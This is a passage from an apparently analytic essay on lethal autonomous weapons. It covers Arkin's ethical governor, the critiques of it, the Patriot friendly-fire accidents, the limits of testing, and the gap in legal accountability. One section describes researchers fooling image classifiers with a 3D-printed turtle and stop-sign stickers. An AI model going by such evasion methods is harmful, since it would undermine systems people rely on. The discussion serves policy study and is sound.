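The fifth step involves the most calculation. The laboratory gave a simulated drone several weapons with invented characteristics, including these three for use against a small convoy:

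| Weapon | Chance of stopping the convoy | Distance at which it endangers non-combatants |
|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 1 foot |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 20 feet |
| 500-pound guided bomb | 90% | 2,000 feet |

The governor starts with the most effective weapon, in this case the bomb. It tries each release point from which the bomb would stop the convoy, rejects any that break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the lowest estimate of casualties and damage. It then compares that harm with the target's military importance, on a scale from 1 to 5. A target rated 1 justifies no civilian harm, a 2 justifies a low level, and a 3 or 4 a medium level. If the harm is too great, the governor moves down to the missile and searches again. If it runs out of weapons, it withholds fire.

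At a rating of 5, the laboratory's table permitted even a high level of civilian harm. The values were hypothetical, but somebody would have to choose real ones, and that choice would determine how many civilian deaths the robot would classify as lawful. Somebody would also have to choose the threshold τ, with similar consequences. An army in a hurry could quickly lower it without changing the law of war in the long-term store.

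### A cemetery and a taxi

The laboratory tested the prototype in a computer simulation. The control program proposed attacking every enemy it identified, to test whether the governor would block attacks when it should. In one test, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, which triggered a prohibition. The location protected the soldiers and any civilian mourners. If the same people had been standing in a field, the governor would have gone on to the next step.

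In the other test, an enemy convoy had stopped near a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. An order required the drone to attack enemy convoys, and no prohibition applied. The governor found a release point from which the bomb would damage neither building but might kill the people in the taxi. It classed this as acceptable and allowed the attack.

Both tests began after the drone had identified the enemy, and the developers said that accurate recognition was a major assumption of their research. The prototype showed that a computer can follow rules of this kind once it has correctly identified the soldiers and the hospital. That has some value, because soldiers do break rules they know well, but it isn't evidence that a robot could make those identifications on a battlefield.

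A governor's design doesn't require the attack to come from a computer, so an army could also use one to block unlawful shots by a soldier or pilot, who would still judge what he was looking at. That would provide much of the restraint Arkin wanted without a fully autonomous weapon.

### Recognising civilians and people who surrender

Noel Sharkey, who had criticised the British definition, was Arkin's most persistent opponent. Robohub's *Ron Arkin and Noel Sharkey debate lethal autonomous weapons at UN* (2014) records that the two opened the CCW's meeting on the subject in Geneva that May.

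Sharkey (2012) argued in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* that robots lacked three things they would need to tell civilians from combatants. Their sensors might detect a human being but not much more. Programmers had no definition of a civilian to put into code, because the law mostly defines a civilian as somebody who isn't a combatant. And even a robot with perfect vision would lack the common sense to interpret what it saw. He noted that the Harpy can recognise an enemy radar but cannot tell whether the radar is on the roof of a school.

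A governor with a good map could help with the school, but people are harder because their legal status can change from one minute to the next. *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from the British campaign group Article 36, explains that civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Fighters gain protection when they are unconscious, shipwrecked, in enemy hands, or too wounded or sick to defend themselves, or when they have clearly shown that they want to surrender. Attackers must do everything feasible to check whether a person is protected.

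Telling civilians from fighters depends partly on judging what a person means to do. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gave the example of a soldier distinguishing a fearful civilian from a threatening fighter, which requires understanding the intention behind the person's actions. In *Twenty seconds to comply*, Sparrow (2015) made a similar point about surrender, arguing that robots would struggle to build an accurate picture of the world from their sensors and that the signals people use to surrender depend on context. Raised arms are the easy case, and the South Korean sentry gun reportedly recognised them, but a man with his arms up may be waving to his friends, and a man with a shattered arm can't raise it.

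Sharkey also divided proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is how to do less damage in an attack that is going ahead, and the US military already had software for it, known as "bugsplat". He imagined a strike near a school with 200 children, where a better choice of bomb would kill 50 of them instead of all 200. The hard problem is whether to attack at all. Arkin's governor addresses this problem, since it can block an attack, but it does so by looking up a limit that a person set in advance, for a target whose importance a person also rated. I doubt Sharkey would count this as the machine solving the problem, and he would have a point.

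He was less fair about the software itself. He dismissed the governor as "merely a suggestion" with no inference engine, although the laboratory's prototype had a simple inference engine that applied the rules. But he was right that the governor depended entirely on recognition systems that others had yet to invent.

### Cummings's four kinds of task

Mary Cummings came to the question from the cockpit. She had been one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots and by 2017 ran a laboratory at Duke University that studied how people work with autonomous machines. That January Cummings (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Warfare*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, sorted tasks by how much uncertainty they involve:

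| Kind of reasoning | Example | Could a machine do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Reading the gauges and keeping an aircraft steady | Yes, with the right sensors |
| Rule | Following the procedure when a fire warning lights up | Often, if the rules cover the situation |
| Knowledge | Landing on the Hudson River after both engines fail, as an airline pilot did in 2009 | No autopilot of the time could |
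| Expertise | Judging quickly, in a confused situation, whether to release a weapon | Not yet |

Machines do well at the top of this table, where the same input reliably calls for the same response. Further down, the rules may not fit the situation, and it may be unclear which rule applies, so a person has to imagine what would happen next and make a judgment. Cummings said that humans and computers are both guessing, but that humans were much better at it when the situation was new.

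By this reasoning, she thought an autonomous drone could conceivably hit a fixed target on a military base with a high probability of success, and noted that many countries had missiles that did so. But she wrote that a drone could not currently tell from live video both that it had found a particular person and that its weapon would kill nobody else.

Her framework also shows that Arkin's governor automated the easier part of the decision. Its prohibitions and orders are rule-based, so they suit a computer. But applying them first requires determining whether the person on the screen is a combatant, and in a town full of people without uniforms that takes knowledge or expertise.

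Some of Cummings's evidence was out of date by 2017, because image recognition had improved a good deal since the 2012 and 2014 results she cited. In those results, one program identified objects correctly 15.8% of the time among 22,000 categories, and others were right 60% to 70% of the time among 1,000. Her more lasting point was that such programs are brittle. They learn patterns from examples, and nobody can guarantee what they will do with something even slightly different from those examples.

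### The toothbrush and the turtle

Software that mistook a baby's toothbrush for a baseball bat was a favourite example of DARPA's director, Arati Prabhakar, and Kendall had borrowed it from her. Breaking Defense described a military equivalent, in which the software mistakes a child with a stick for a terrorist with a gun. It also presented Arkin's argument that rules of engagement resemble a computer program, because they tell soldiers to fire if certain conditions hold, and that a computer applying them would never be enraged, terrified or short of sleep.

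Soldiers have also mistaken harmless objects for weapons, but hardly anyone would have made the software's mistake with the toothbrush. A commander's experience of soldiers is therefore a poor guide to where the software will go wrong.

In 2017 researchers showed that people could cause such errors on purpose, with real objects. A group of MIT students 3D-printed a toy turtle with a pattern on its shell that made one of Google's image classifiers label it a rifle from most angles. Another team put a few stickers on a stop sign and made a classifier label it a speed limit sign. The students had detailed knowledge of the program, which an enemy might not have, but an enemy has more reason to try. Fighters could disguise a rifle as something harmless, or make a bus resemble a tank and film the resulting attack. Years earlier, Sharkey had noticed British teenagers using a simpler method, putting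 their hoods up to defeat surveillance cameras.

### When 99% accuracy is not enough

Even a very accurate classifier can be dangerous where civilians far outnumber fighters. Suppose a town has 1,000 people, 10 of them fighters, and the software correctly classifies 99% of fighters and 99% of civilians. It would probably flag all 10 fighters, but it would also wrongly flag 1% of the 990 civilians, or about 10 people. About half of the people it flags would therefore be civilians, even though it classifies 99% of the town correctly.

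The result depends on how many fighters there are:

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 5 | 1% |
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 8% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.99 | 91% |

To reduce the civilian share to 1% in the town with 10 fighters, the software would have to classify about 99.99% of civilians correctly. Arkin's patient robot might reach that accuracy by looking twice. If the second look were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated, only about one civilian in 10,000 would be flagged both times. But the errors would probably be related, since a program that mistakes a toothbrush for a bat is likely to make the same mistake a second later. A different sensor, or a person, would be a better check.

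This arithmetic shows that no single accuracy figure makes a weapon acceptable everywhere, since a classifier that is tolerable against an armoured column in the desert could be appalling in a market. It can't show that soldiers are safer than machines, because a soldier who was right 99% of the time would flag the same number of civilians.

Arkin had reached much the same conclusion by different reasoning. In his 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he ruled out using such robots in the counterinsurgency wars of the time. He had in mind narrow situations in wars between states, with the robots working alongside soldiers rather than replacing the infantry. Many people who quoted him, on either side of the debate, left out these limits.

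### Why Arkin wanted a moratorium

He was cautious about the technology, so he supported the moratorium on deployment that a UN human rights investigator had called for in 2013. He admitted that nobody had solved the problem of telling targets apart on the spot or recognising people who were wounded or surrendering. He still held that view in 2017, when he told Communications of the ACM's *Potential and Peril* that armies should not use autonomous weapons unless the weapons could at least match human fighters.

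He opposed a permanent ban because he thought it would stop the research before anyone knew whether robots would kill fewer civilians. If they did, he argued, armies might have a moral duty to use them. He noted that Human Rights Watch had taken a similar view of precision-guided bombs in cities, which he thought was hard to reconcile with its call to ban autonomous weapons. The comparison supports his case only if the robots choose targets reliably. Guidance makes a bomb more likely to hit the target a person chose, but an autonomous weapon selects the target itself and can send an accurate bomb to the wrong place.

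Arkin also described the Pentagon's 2012 directive as close to a "quasi-moratorium", but this overstated its limits, since three officials could approve almost anything it restricted. In a collection published by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), he wrote that ethical software for robots was still in the early stages of basic research and that its use in battle was "likely a decade or two away".

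### What the Ukrainian figures measure

In 2012 Sharkey thought robots might acquire some limited visual discrimination, in narrow circumstances, within fifty years. By 2025 Ukrainian drones had exceeded his expectations in at least one respect, since the software on some of them could already pick out vehicles. But civilians also drive cars and motorcycles, so recognising a vehicle is not enough to identify its driver as a soldier.

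The success rates from Ukraine don't settle Arkin's question either, because they mostly measure how often a drone hit the target its pilot had chosen. If a pilot mistakes a family's car for an army vehicle and the drone hits it, the guidance has still worked. The ministry did not report testing for that kind of mistake in its September 2026 trial.

A fair test of Arkin's claim would present the same scenes to soldiers, remote pilots and machines, and count how many civilians and surrendering fighters each group targeted. It would also need to count how often each group correctly held fire. Strike statistics are a poor measure of this because holding fire leaves no wreckage or strike video.

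## Can such weapons be tested and kept under control?

Arkin compared robots with soldiers on the assumption that the robots would work as designed. Some of the people who had worked longest with automated weapons doubted that armies could count on this. John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had studied the Patriot missile defence system since the late 1970s. Paul Scharre had led the drafting of the Pentagon's directive. Neither man wanted to do without automation, and both cited the same two accidents, in which Patriot batteries shot down allied aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

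### The Tornado

Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. An American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The Tornado's flight path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and a symbol on the crew's screen showed one coming directly at them. The battery sent the aircraft a coded query but got no reply.

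The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men on board. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main, the pilot, and David Williams, the navigator.

The inquiry summary, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had obeyed their rules of engagement. It blamed a long list of other things, including these:

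- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The inquiry thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have.
- The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft used.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery, so they knew little about who else was in the sky.

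A working transponder would have saved the aircraft. Waiting a little longer would probably have saved it too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

### The Hornet

Commanders then tried to add a safeguard. They kept Patriot in its automatic mode but had the batteries put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody made the launchers ready again. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how this went wrong on 2 April:

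1. Electromagnetic interference produced a false track, which the system reported as an incoming ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare.
3. The batteries under him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. He either did not know about the mode or forgot it in the heat of the moment.
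4. The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the place where the missile should have been. There was no missile, but there was a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet.

The interceptor destroyed the Hornet and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). The fourth step is Hawley's reconstruction, which Scharre (2016) treats as a possibility in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. Scharre says Army investigators never established why the interceptor hit the Hornet.

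Patriot nearly caused a third disaster. The day after Patriot destroyed the Tornado, a battery locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and destroyed its radar, but nobody died. The Air Force eventually barred Patriot batteries from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence.

The Defense Science Board (2005) judged Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, eight successfully and the ninth probably so, and none hurt anyone in the coalition. But coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights in the same period. The board thought a largely automatic system was right for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to skies crowded with friendly aircraft.

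### Why supervision decayed

Hawley traced the trouble to the origin of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers had adapted it from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there during a nuclear war would have been hostile, and a mistake would hardly have mattered. Patriot monitors a lower and much more crowded part of the sky. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it advised against using the automatic mode.

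That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles because people were too slow. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was delighted, and it then reduced its crews' experience and training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes a briefing in which the Army admitted that officers had spent twelve years training mainly for ballistic missiles, and that their skill at keeping track of everything else had "atrophied".

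Hawley had warned of this in a 1992 paper. Twelve years later, he gave it to the head of the Army's inquiry, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him it had predicted everything that happened. This is Hawley's own account, and it favours him, but a separate finding by the Defense Science Board supports part of it. The board found that the system for identifying friendly forces had performed badly in many exercises before the war, and could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

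A series of operational tests had also shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, according to Hawley's (2007) *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study of how the Army had fitted the system to its operators. Engineers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and training did not cover it. This complicates the question of whether such weapons can be tested, because at least two of the faults behind the loss of the Tornado had been found in advance and the Army still went to war with them.

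More broadly, Hawley argued that automation leaves people with work they are bad at. A Patriot operator had little to do most of the time, but had to watch for a rare emergency, understand it at once and overrule a machine that was nearly always right. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that a highly automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and he was no longer sure what good enough training would look like.

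The problem also affects civilian machines. Freedburg (2017), writing for Breaking Defense, listed Patriot with Tesla cars and Airbus jets as machines that had killed people because their operators could not switch quickly enough from monitoring to taking control. In 2009 the autopilot of an Air France jet handed control back to the pilots over the Atlantic when its airspeed sensors froze. According to Scharre, the aircraft was flying normally at the time. The confused pilots stalled it, and all 228 people on board died.

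Hawley still thought armies needed automatic modes, because people could not cope with a large salvo of ballistic missiles. He asked for three changes. Crews should begin by assuming that the system makes mistakes, and trust it more only as experience justifies it. They should train on hard and confusing cases rather than drills. Engineers should test prototypes with expert operators while the design can still change, because the Pentagon usually left serious evaluation until the design was nearly complete.

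After 2003, the Army accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's output. But it didn't lengthen the training much, and Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred when tests departed from the script.

### The damage before anyone can stop it

Scharre argued that all weapons sometimes fail, but that an autonomous weapon can do far more damage than a supervised one before a person intervenes. The amount of damage depends on how destructive the weapon is, how fast it fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long it takes someone to stop it.

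He compared four weapons that attack radars. Suppose they all have the same faulty seeker, which mistakes friendly radars for hostile ones:

| Weapon | Time it has to search | What one faulty weapon could do |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at a particular radar | About 4½ minutes of flight | Hit one wrong target, close to where the pilot aimed |
| Harpy | More than 2½ hours | Hit one wrong target anywhere in a wide area |
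| Drone that asks permission for each strike (hypothetical) | Hours | Hit a wrong target each time a person approves one |
| Drone that needs no permission (hypothetical) | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | Hit wrong targets until it runs out of missiles |

The seeker is equally bad in every row. Only the last weapon can repeat its mistake again and again without another human decision.

A fault in the software is likely to be in every copy of the weapon. Scharre argued that people are safer in this respect because they make different mistakes, and thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at once. For example, if 100 soldiers each have an independent 1% chance of firing on their own side in some situation, on average one will do it, and the chance that six or more will is about 1 in 2,000. If 100 identical machines have a 1% chance of sharing a flaw that makes them all fire on their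 own side, the average is still one, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that all 100 will do it.

Real soldiers do not err independently, though, as the Patriot case shows. The Army taught its crews the same drills and the same trust in the computer, so another crew that saw the same symbol would quite possibly have fired too. Training can spread a fault across an army, though less perfectly than software does. Software is also easier to correct, since an engineer who finds the flaw can repair every copy, but this helps little if the flaw first appears when a hundred weapons are already in the air.

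Scharre thought the people in charge of Patriot had prevented worse harm by halting the system once they saw that something was wrong, whereas a fully autonomous version might have kept firing. This is plausible, because the confusion that killed the Tornado's crew could have recurred with other aircraft. But the evidence concerns commanders who changed the rules between two accidents ten days apart, and no operator noticed either mistake in time to stop the shot.

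### Flash crashes and flash wars

Scharre warned of a "flash war", in which opposing machines react to each other so fast that a conflict escalates before anyone can stop it. He drew the comparison from the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. Regulators found that a program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally have taken several hours to sell, and that high-speed trading programs reacting to it had driven prices down. Other researchers disputed this account, and prosecutors later charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre acknowledged the dispute and claimed only that automated trading had made the crash worse.

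The comparison holds in some ways. Rival armies, like rival traders, keep their programs secret, so nobody can test how the two sides' machines will behave together. An opponent who works out how a program reacts can also trigger that reaction on purpose.

The most worrying difference, as Scharre himself pointed out, is that war has no equivalent of the circuit breakers that stock exchanges use to halt trading when prices move too fast. On one day in August 2015, these tripped more than 1,000 times. A missile strike also cannot be reversed in the way that the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades of May 2010.

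Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs all track the same prices and can respond repeatedly within thousandths of a second. A drone has to be near its enemy, detect it and fire a missile that takes time to arrive, and it eventually runs out of missiles. Two patrols could still start shooting at each other by mistake, but this would become a war within minutes only if governments had connected many more weapons to the same automatic response, or if their leaders treated the clash as a deliberate attack. The comparison fits conflict on computer networks better, because attacks there travel almost as fast as trades.

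Such a mistake is most dangerous in a crisis. Scharre imagined an autonomous drone patrolling a tense border and attacking a legitimate military target when its government did not want to fight. The attack might start a war even though the drone had identified its target correctly.

He contrasted this with the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. In 1983 a warning system told Petrov that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. He thought a first strike with only five missiles made no sense, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. Satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches. The Patriot crew also faced a false alarm with a person in the loop, but they had a minute to decide, a poor view of the wider situation and instructions to trust the computer.

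### Thirty thousand tests

Could engineers find such faults beforehand? Suppose an army will accept an autonomous weapon only if it attacks friendly forces less than once in 10,000 encounters. If testers present it with friendly vehicles and it never attacks one, how many trials do they need?

If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, testers need enough trials that a weapon with a rate of *p* would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all. So (1 − *p*)ⁿ must be no more than 0.05, which works out at *n* ≈ 3/*p*:

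| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, without a single failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

At ten trials a day, 30,000 trials would take more than eight years. One failure would raise the number needed to about 47,000. A weapon ten times safer than required would have a one in four chance of failing at least once in the first 30,000 trials.

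These numbers also assume that the trials fairly represent the conditions the weapon will meet in war. Thirty thousand error-free runs in a desert are weak evidence of how it will perform in a town, or against an enemy who has started to disguise his vehicles. If engineers change the target-recognition software, the old results may no longer apply. The Pentagon's 2023 directive addresses this problem by requiring a new review after major changes.

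Scharre noted that even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 may be unsafe if a weapon has many encounters. The Defense Science Board thought Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. At 1 in 10,000, each million observations would produce 100 attacks on friends. Patriot did better than that standard when measured by flights, as it shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or about 1 in 20,000. But two of its eleven engagements were against friends, a rate of 18% that the Army called unacceptable. Anyone who says that a weapon is 99.99% safe therefore has to specify what is being counted, such as observations, flights or launches.

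Armies don't need to test a soldier 30,000 times before giving him a rifle, because they have long experience of how soldiers go wrong, and a recruit is similar enough to earlier recruits for that experience to apply. A new kind of software has no such record, so it needs more tests, though it is reasonable to object that this seems unfair to the machine. A simple weapon that shoots at anything approaching a ship faster than a certain speed also needs fewer tests, because engineers can work out from its rules what it will do.

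### What the government's advisers concluded

In 2016 the Defense Science Board called for immediate action on autonomy. Its members saw trust as an obstacle to adoption and acknowledged that existing test methods were inadequate for software that learns and adapts. They recommended developing better methods while adoption went ahead. The board's earlier panel on Patriot had instead asked for more operator involvement and control. The two recommendations are compatible if autonomy spreads first to jobs such as logistics and reconnaissance, where a mistake is less likely to kill anyone.

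JASON, an independent group of scientists who advise the American government, was more worried about learned systems. Its January 2017 report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence Relevant to DoD*, describes recent progress in neural networks as impressive. But a large network has millions or billions of learned numerical settings, and the scientists thought it impossible to understand exactly how these produce a result or to know how the network would respond to every possible input. They considered such networks immature in reliability, accountability and resistance to attack. They were also unsure whether engineers could verify a network as they verify ordinary software, and they considered this a serious problem for lethal weapons.

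Patriot's classification rules were written down, so the British inquiry could see that they were too broad and recommend tighter ones. If a neural network had mistaken the Tornado for a missile, the inquiry would have had no such rule to examine. Engineers could have trained the network on more pictures of descending aircraft and tested it again, but they would not have known for certain what else they had changed.

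Even ordinary software is hard to check completely. Scharre cites estimates that very rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per 1,000 lines of code. At that rate, the F-35 fighter, which has more than 20 million lines, would still have between 2,000 and 10,000 errors. Most would presumably be harmless, but testers can't tell whether an error is harmless until they find it.

### Simulation, limits and staged fielding

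Simulation is the obvious way to reach 30,000 trials. A computer can run them overnight, vary the weather and include situations too dangerous to stage. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include. When eight F-22 fighters first flew across the Pacific, their computers shut down as they crossed the international date line. The date line was well known, but testing had not revealed how it would affect the software. Simulation is better at finding faults than at proving there are none, unless engineers keep checking its results against real trials.

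The better reply is to use the weapon only where a failure would do little harm. The expected number of wrong attacks is the failure rate multiplied by the number of encounters, and a commander can reduce the encounters much more easily than an engineer can reduce the failure rate. Suppose a weapon has passed 299 trials, so testers are confident only that it fails less than once in 100 encounters. They would expect at most 0.02 wrong attacks in waters where it will meet two friendly vessels, but there could be as many as 10 in a harbour with 1,000 vessels.

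Scharre thought that armed forces could already use some autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles or under the sea, where there are no civilians, if they limited the area, time and type of target tightly enough. Carrying less ammunition also limits the damage a weapon can do. But the most tightly restricted weapons are often the least useful, because autonomy is most attractive where commanders know less about what is in an area. When they know exactly what is there, they can often choose the targets themselves.

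An army can also introduce a weapon in stages, first letting it recommend targets, then letting it fire under supervision in a quiet area, and giving it more freedom if it does well. This resembles Hawley's advice to build trust through experience. But Patriot also became automated gradually, over about 25 years, and the Army did not properly change crews' training as their role shifted from operating the system to supervising it. Staged fielding needs someone with the authority to send the weapon back a stage, and doing so would probably have been unpopular after a successful war such as the one in 1991.

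The US Navy has shown that a military organisation can maintain this kind of discipline. Between 1915 and 1963 it lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a strict programme covering design, materials and testing, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under the programme. Scharre doubted that many other organisations could match this. A small community of specialists looks after submarines, while armies want autonomous weapons that are cheap, numerous and quick to replace.

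### Danzig's warning

Officials who worried about these risks usually promised to keep a human in the loop. In 2018 Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, argued in *Technology Roulette*, published by Scharre's think tank, that this safeguard had little value and was becoming less useful. He reasoned that people depend on machines for their information, often have too little time to question it, and make mistakes of their own. He expected complex new technologies to produce accidents whatever their owners did, and thought America's technological lead might increase the danger, because rivals would copy its inventions and spend less on safety.

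The Tornado illustrates his point almost perfectly. Scharre reports that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that a human approved the shot. Everything that person knew about the target came from the computer, except for the missing reply to the query, which the computer had also taken into account, so he added a delay but hardly any independent judgment.

A human operator can still be useful. Scharre describes an American crew over Serbia in 1999 who were steering a missile towards a suspected radar using the picture from its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. He had a picture he could interpret, controls that worked and evidently no instruction to trust the coordinates. Human control is useful under those conditions, but a promise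 to keep a human in the loop does not guarantee them.

### Drone boats and test ranges in 2025 and 2026

Recent American failures have mostly involved how machines move rather than how they choose targets. Reuters reported in August 2025 that an unmanned boat had stalled during a US Navy test off California the month before, and that another had run into it, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. In a separate test a few weeks earlier, a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain, who survived, into the sea. Reuters's sources blamed both software failures and human error.

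In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal described another Navy exercise, held that May, in which more than a dozen drone boats using Anduril software stopped responding to commands and shut themselves down. This was a small example of the repeated fault Scharre described, in which many machines fail together. Shutting down is normally the safe response, but at sea it left disabled boats in other vessels' way, and sailors warned that someone could be killed. Anduril said that failures were a normal part of developing weapons. That is true, and it is much better for them to happen in an exercise. But the fact that failures are normal also makes independent testing more important, and in May 2025 Hegseth had ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to cut its staff by about half.

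Ukraine's wartime drone trial of September 2026 set a pass mark of two hits in three attempts, a tiny test compared with 30,000 runs. Even three hits out of three would only have shown, with 95% confidence, that a system fails less than 63% of the time. This may be good enough for a cheap drone aimed at a vehicle that a pilot has chosen, because a miss usually wastes only the drone. A weapon that chooses its own targets would need far more attempts.

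## Who answers for a killing decided by a machine

Even a weapon that has passed thousands of trials will sometimes attack the wrong people, and their families will want to know who is to blame. Opponents of autonomous weapons often conflated three claims. The first is that no court could hold anybody legally responsible if a machine selected and killed someone unlawfully. The second is that being killed by a machine wrongs the victim, even if he was a lawful target and the machine selected him correctly. The third is about the people who do the killing. General Selva told the Senate that American forces take their values to war, and so should not put robots in charge of the decision to kill.

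These claims are independent. A new criminal law might make somebody responsible for a killing without making the machine's decision any more respectful of the person it kills. A machine that never broke the law would give the courts nothing to punish, but Selva could still object to it.

### An unlawful strike on a farm road

Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007) asked who should be responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. At the time, the US Army hoped to have a "robot army" ready by 2012.

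An army sends a drone to search 20 square kilometres of farmland for three hours and attack pickup trucks with mounted machine guns. After two hours it finds a pickup carrying irrigation pipes and six children. The software mistakes a pipe for a gun barrel, and the drone fires. Its camera has recorded the children clearly, but nobody programmed the software to look for them. A soldier who saw the same pictures and fired anyway would have committed a war crime.

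| | What they knew | Why a criminal charge would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | That morning's intelligence said the farmers had left. Nobody told him that families were coming back. | He ordered attacks on armed trucks and did not intend to kill civilians |
| Operator | The drone was working at launch. The radio link failed 20 minutes later. | She could neither see the truck nor stop the attack |
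| Programmer | The software made occasional mistakes, but he had never tested it on pipes | He neither intended nor foresaw this attack |
| Manufacturer | The test results, which it gave to the army | It built what the army had specified |
| State | The weapon had passed its legal review and its trials, which took place in a desert | International criminal courts try people, not states |

*Mind the Gap*, a 2015 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, explains why the law has trouble assigning responsibility for a killing decided by a machine. A crime normally requires a guilty state of mind as well as an act, and a robot has no state of mind. The people involved are directly guilty only if they meant to commit a crime with the robot, for example by sending it to kill civilians.

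Prosecutors might turn to command responsibility, the rule that holds a superior responsible for crimes by his subordinates. They would have to show that a subordinate committed a crime, that the commander knew or should have known about it, and that he failed to prevent or punish it. The drone cannot commit a crime, so the case would fail. Even if a court overlooked that, the commander did not know about the truck, had no radio link with which to stop the attack, and would achieve nothing by punishing the drone afterwards.

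The families could sue instead, but in the United States they would probably lose. The military is immune from suits over its policy decisions, wartime combat operations and acts abroad. A contractor is protected if it followed the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the military. Even without these protections, the families would have to prove that the drone was defective. That could be difficult, because the drone may have worked as its designers intended, and there may be no comparable weapon to show that a safer design was possible.

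International law makes a state responsible for what its armed forces do, whichever weapon they use, so the state may owe compensation. Human Rights Watch considered a scheme that would pay victims without requiring proof of fault, but objected that compensation doesn't condemn or punish anyone.

Someone could sometimes be held responsible for a killing decided by a machine. If an officer had told the commander that families were on the road and he had launched the drone anyway, prosecutors would have a much stronger case against him. If the manufacturer had seen its software confuse pipes with guns and hidden the results, it could lose its protection as a contractor. The gap in responsibility arises when a machine does something that would be a crime if a soldier did it, but every person involved has behaved reasonably or made only a small mistake.

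Human control doesn't guarantee that someone is guilty of a crime either. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado had obeyed their rules of engagement, and an honest mistake is not normally a war crime. But a court can convict the soldier who fires at a truck full of children he can see, because he has made no such mistake. Replacing him with the drone removes the one person who would clearly have been guilty.

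Some defenders of autonomous weapons thought accountability mattered less than the number of deaths. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) quotes two of them warning against giving up "real-world gains" for the principle that a human must always be held accountable. For example, if soldiers would kill 100 civilians in a campaign and machines would kill 60, most civilians would presumably choose the machines, even if courts would punish five of the soldiers and nobody would be punished for the deaths caused by machines.

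Human Rights Watch replied that accountability also deters future violations. Fear of punishment cannot deter a robot, but it can make a commander more careful about where he sends one. If commanders know they will never face charges, they may use the machines in more crowded places, and the 60 deaths could become 120. The defenders' argument holds only if the machines stay safer when commanders no longer fear punishment.

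### Commanders and weapons they cannot recall

Commanders already answer for weapons they cannot call back, as General Perkins said of the artillery shell. On this view, a person is responsible for each engagement because he launched the weapon, even if he does not control the engagement itself. This is a good reply when he can predict what the weapon will do. If the commander had watched the farm road himself, seen an armed truck and given the drone two minutes to find it, he would have had little excuse if it had hit anything else.

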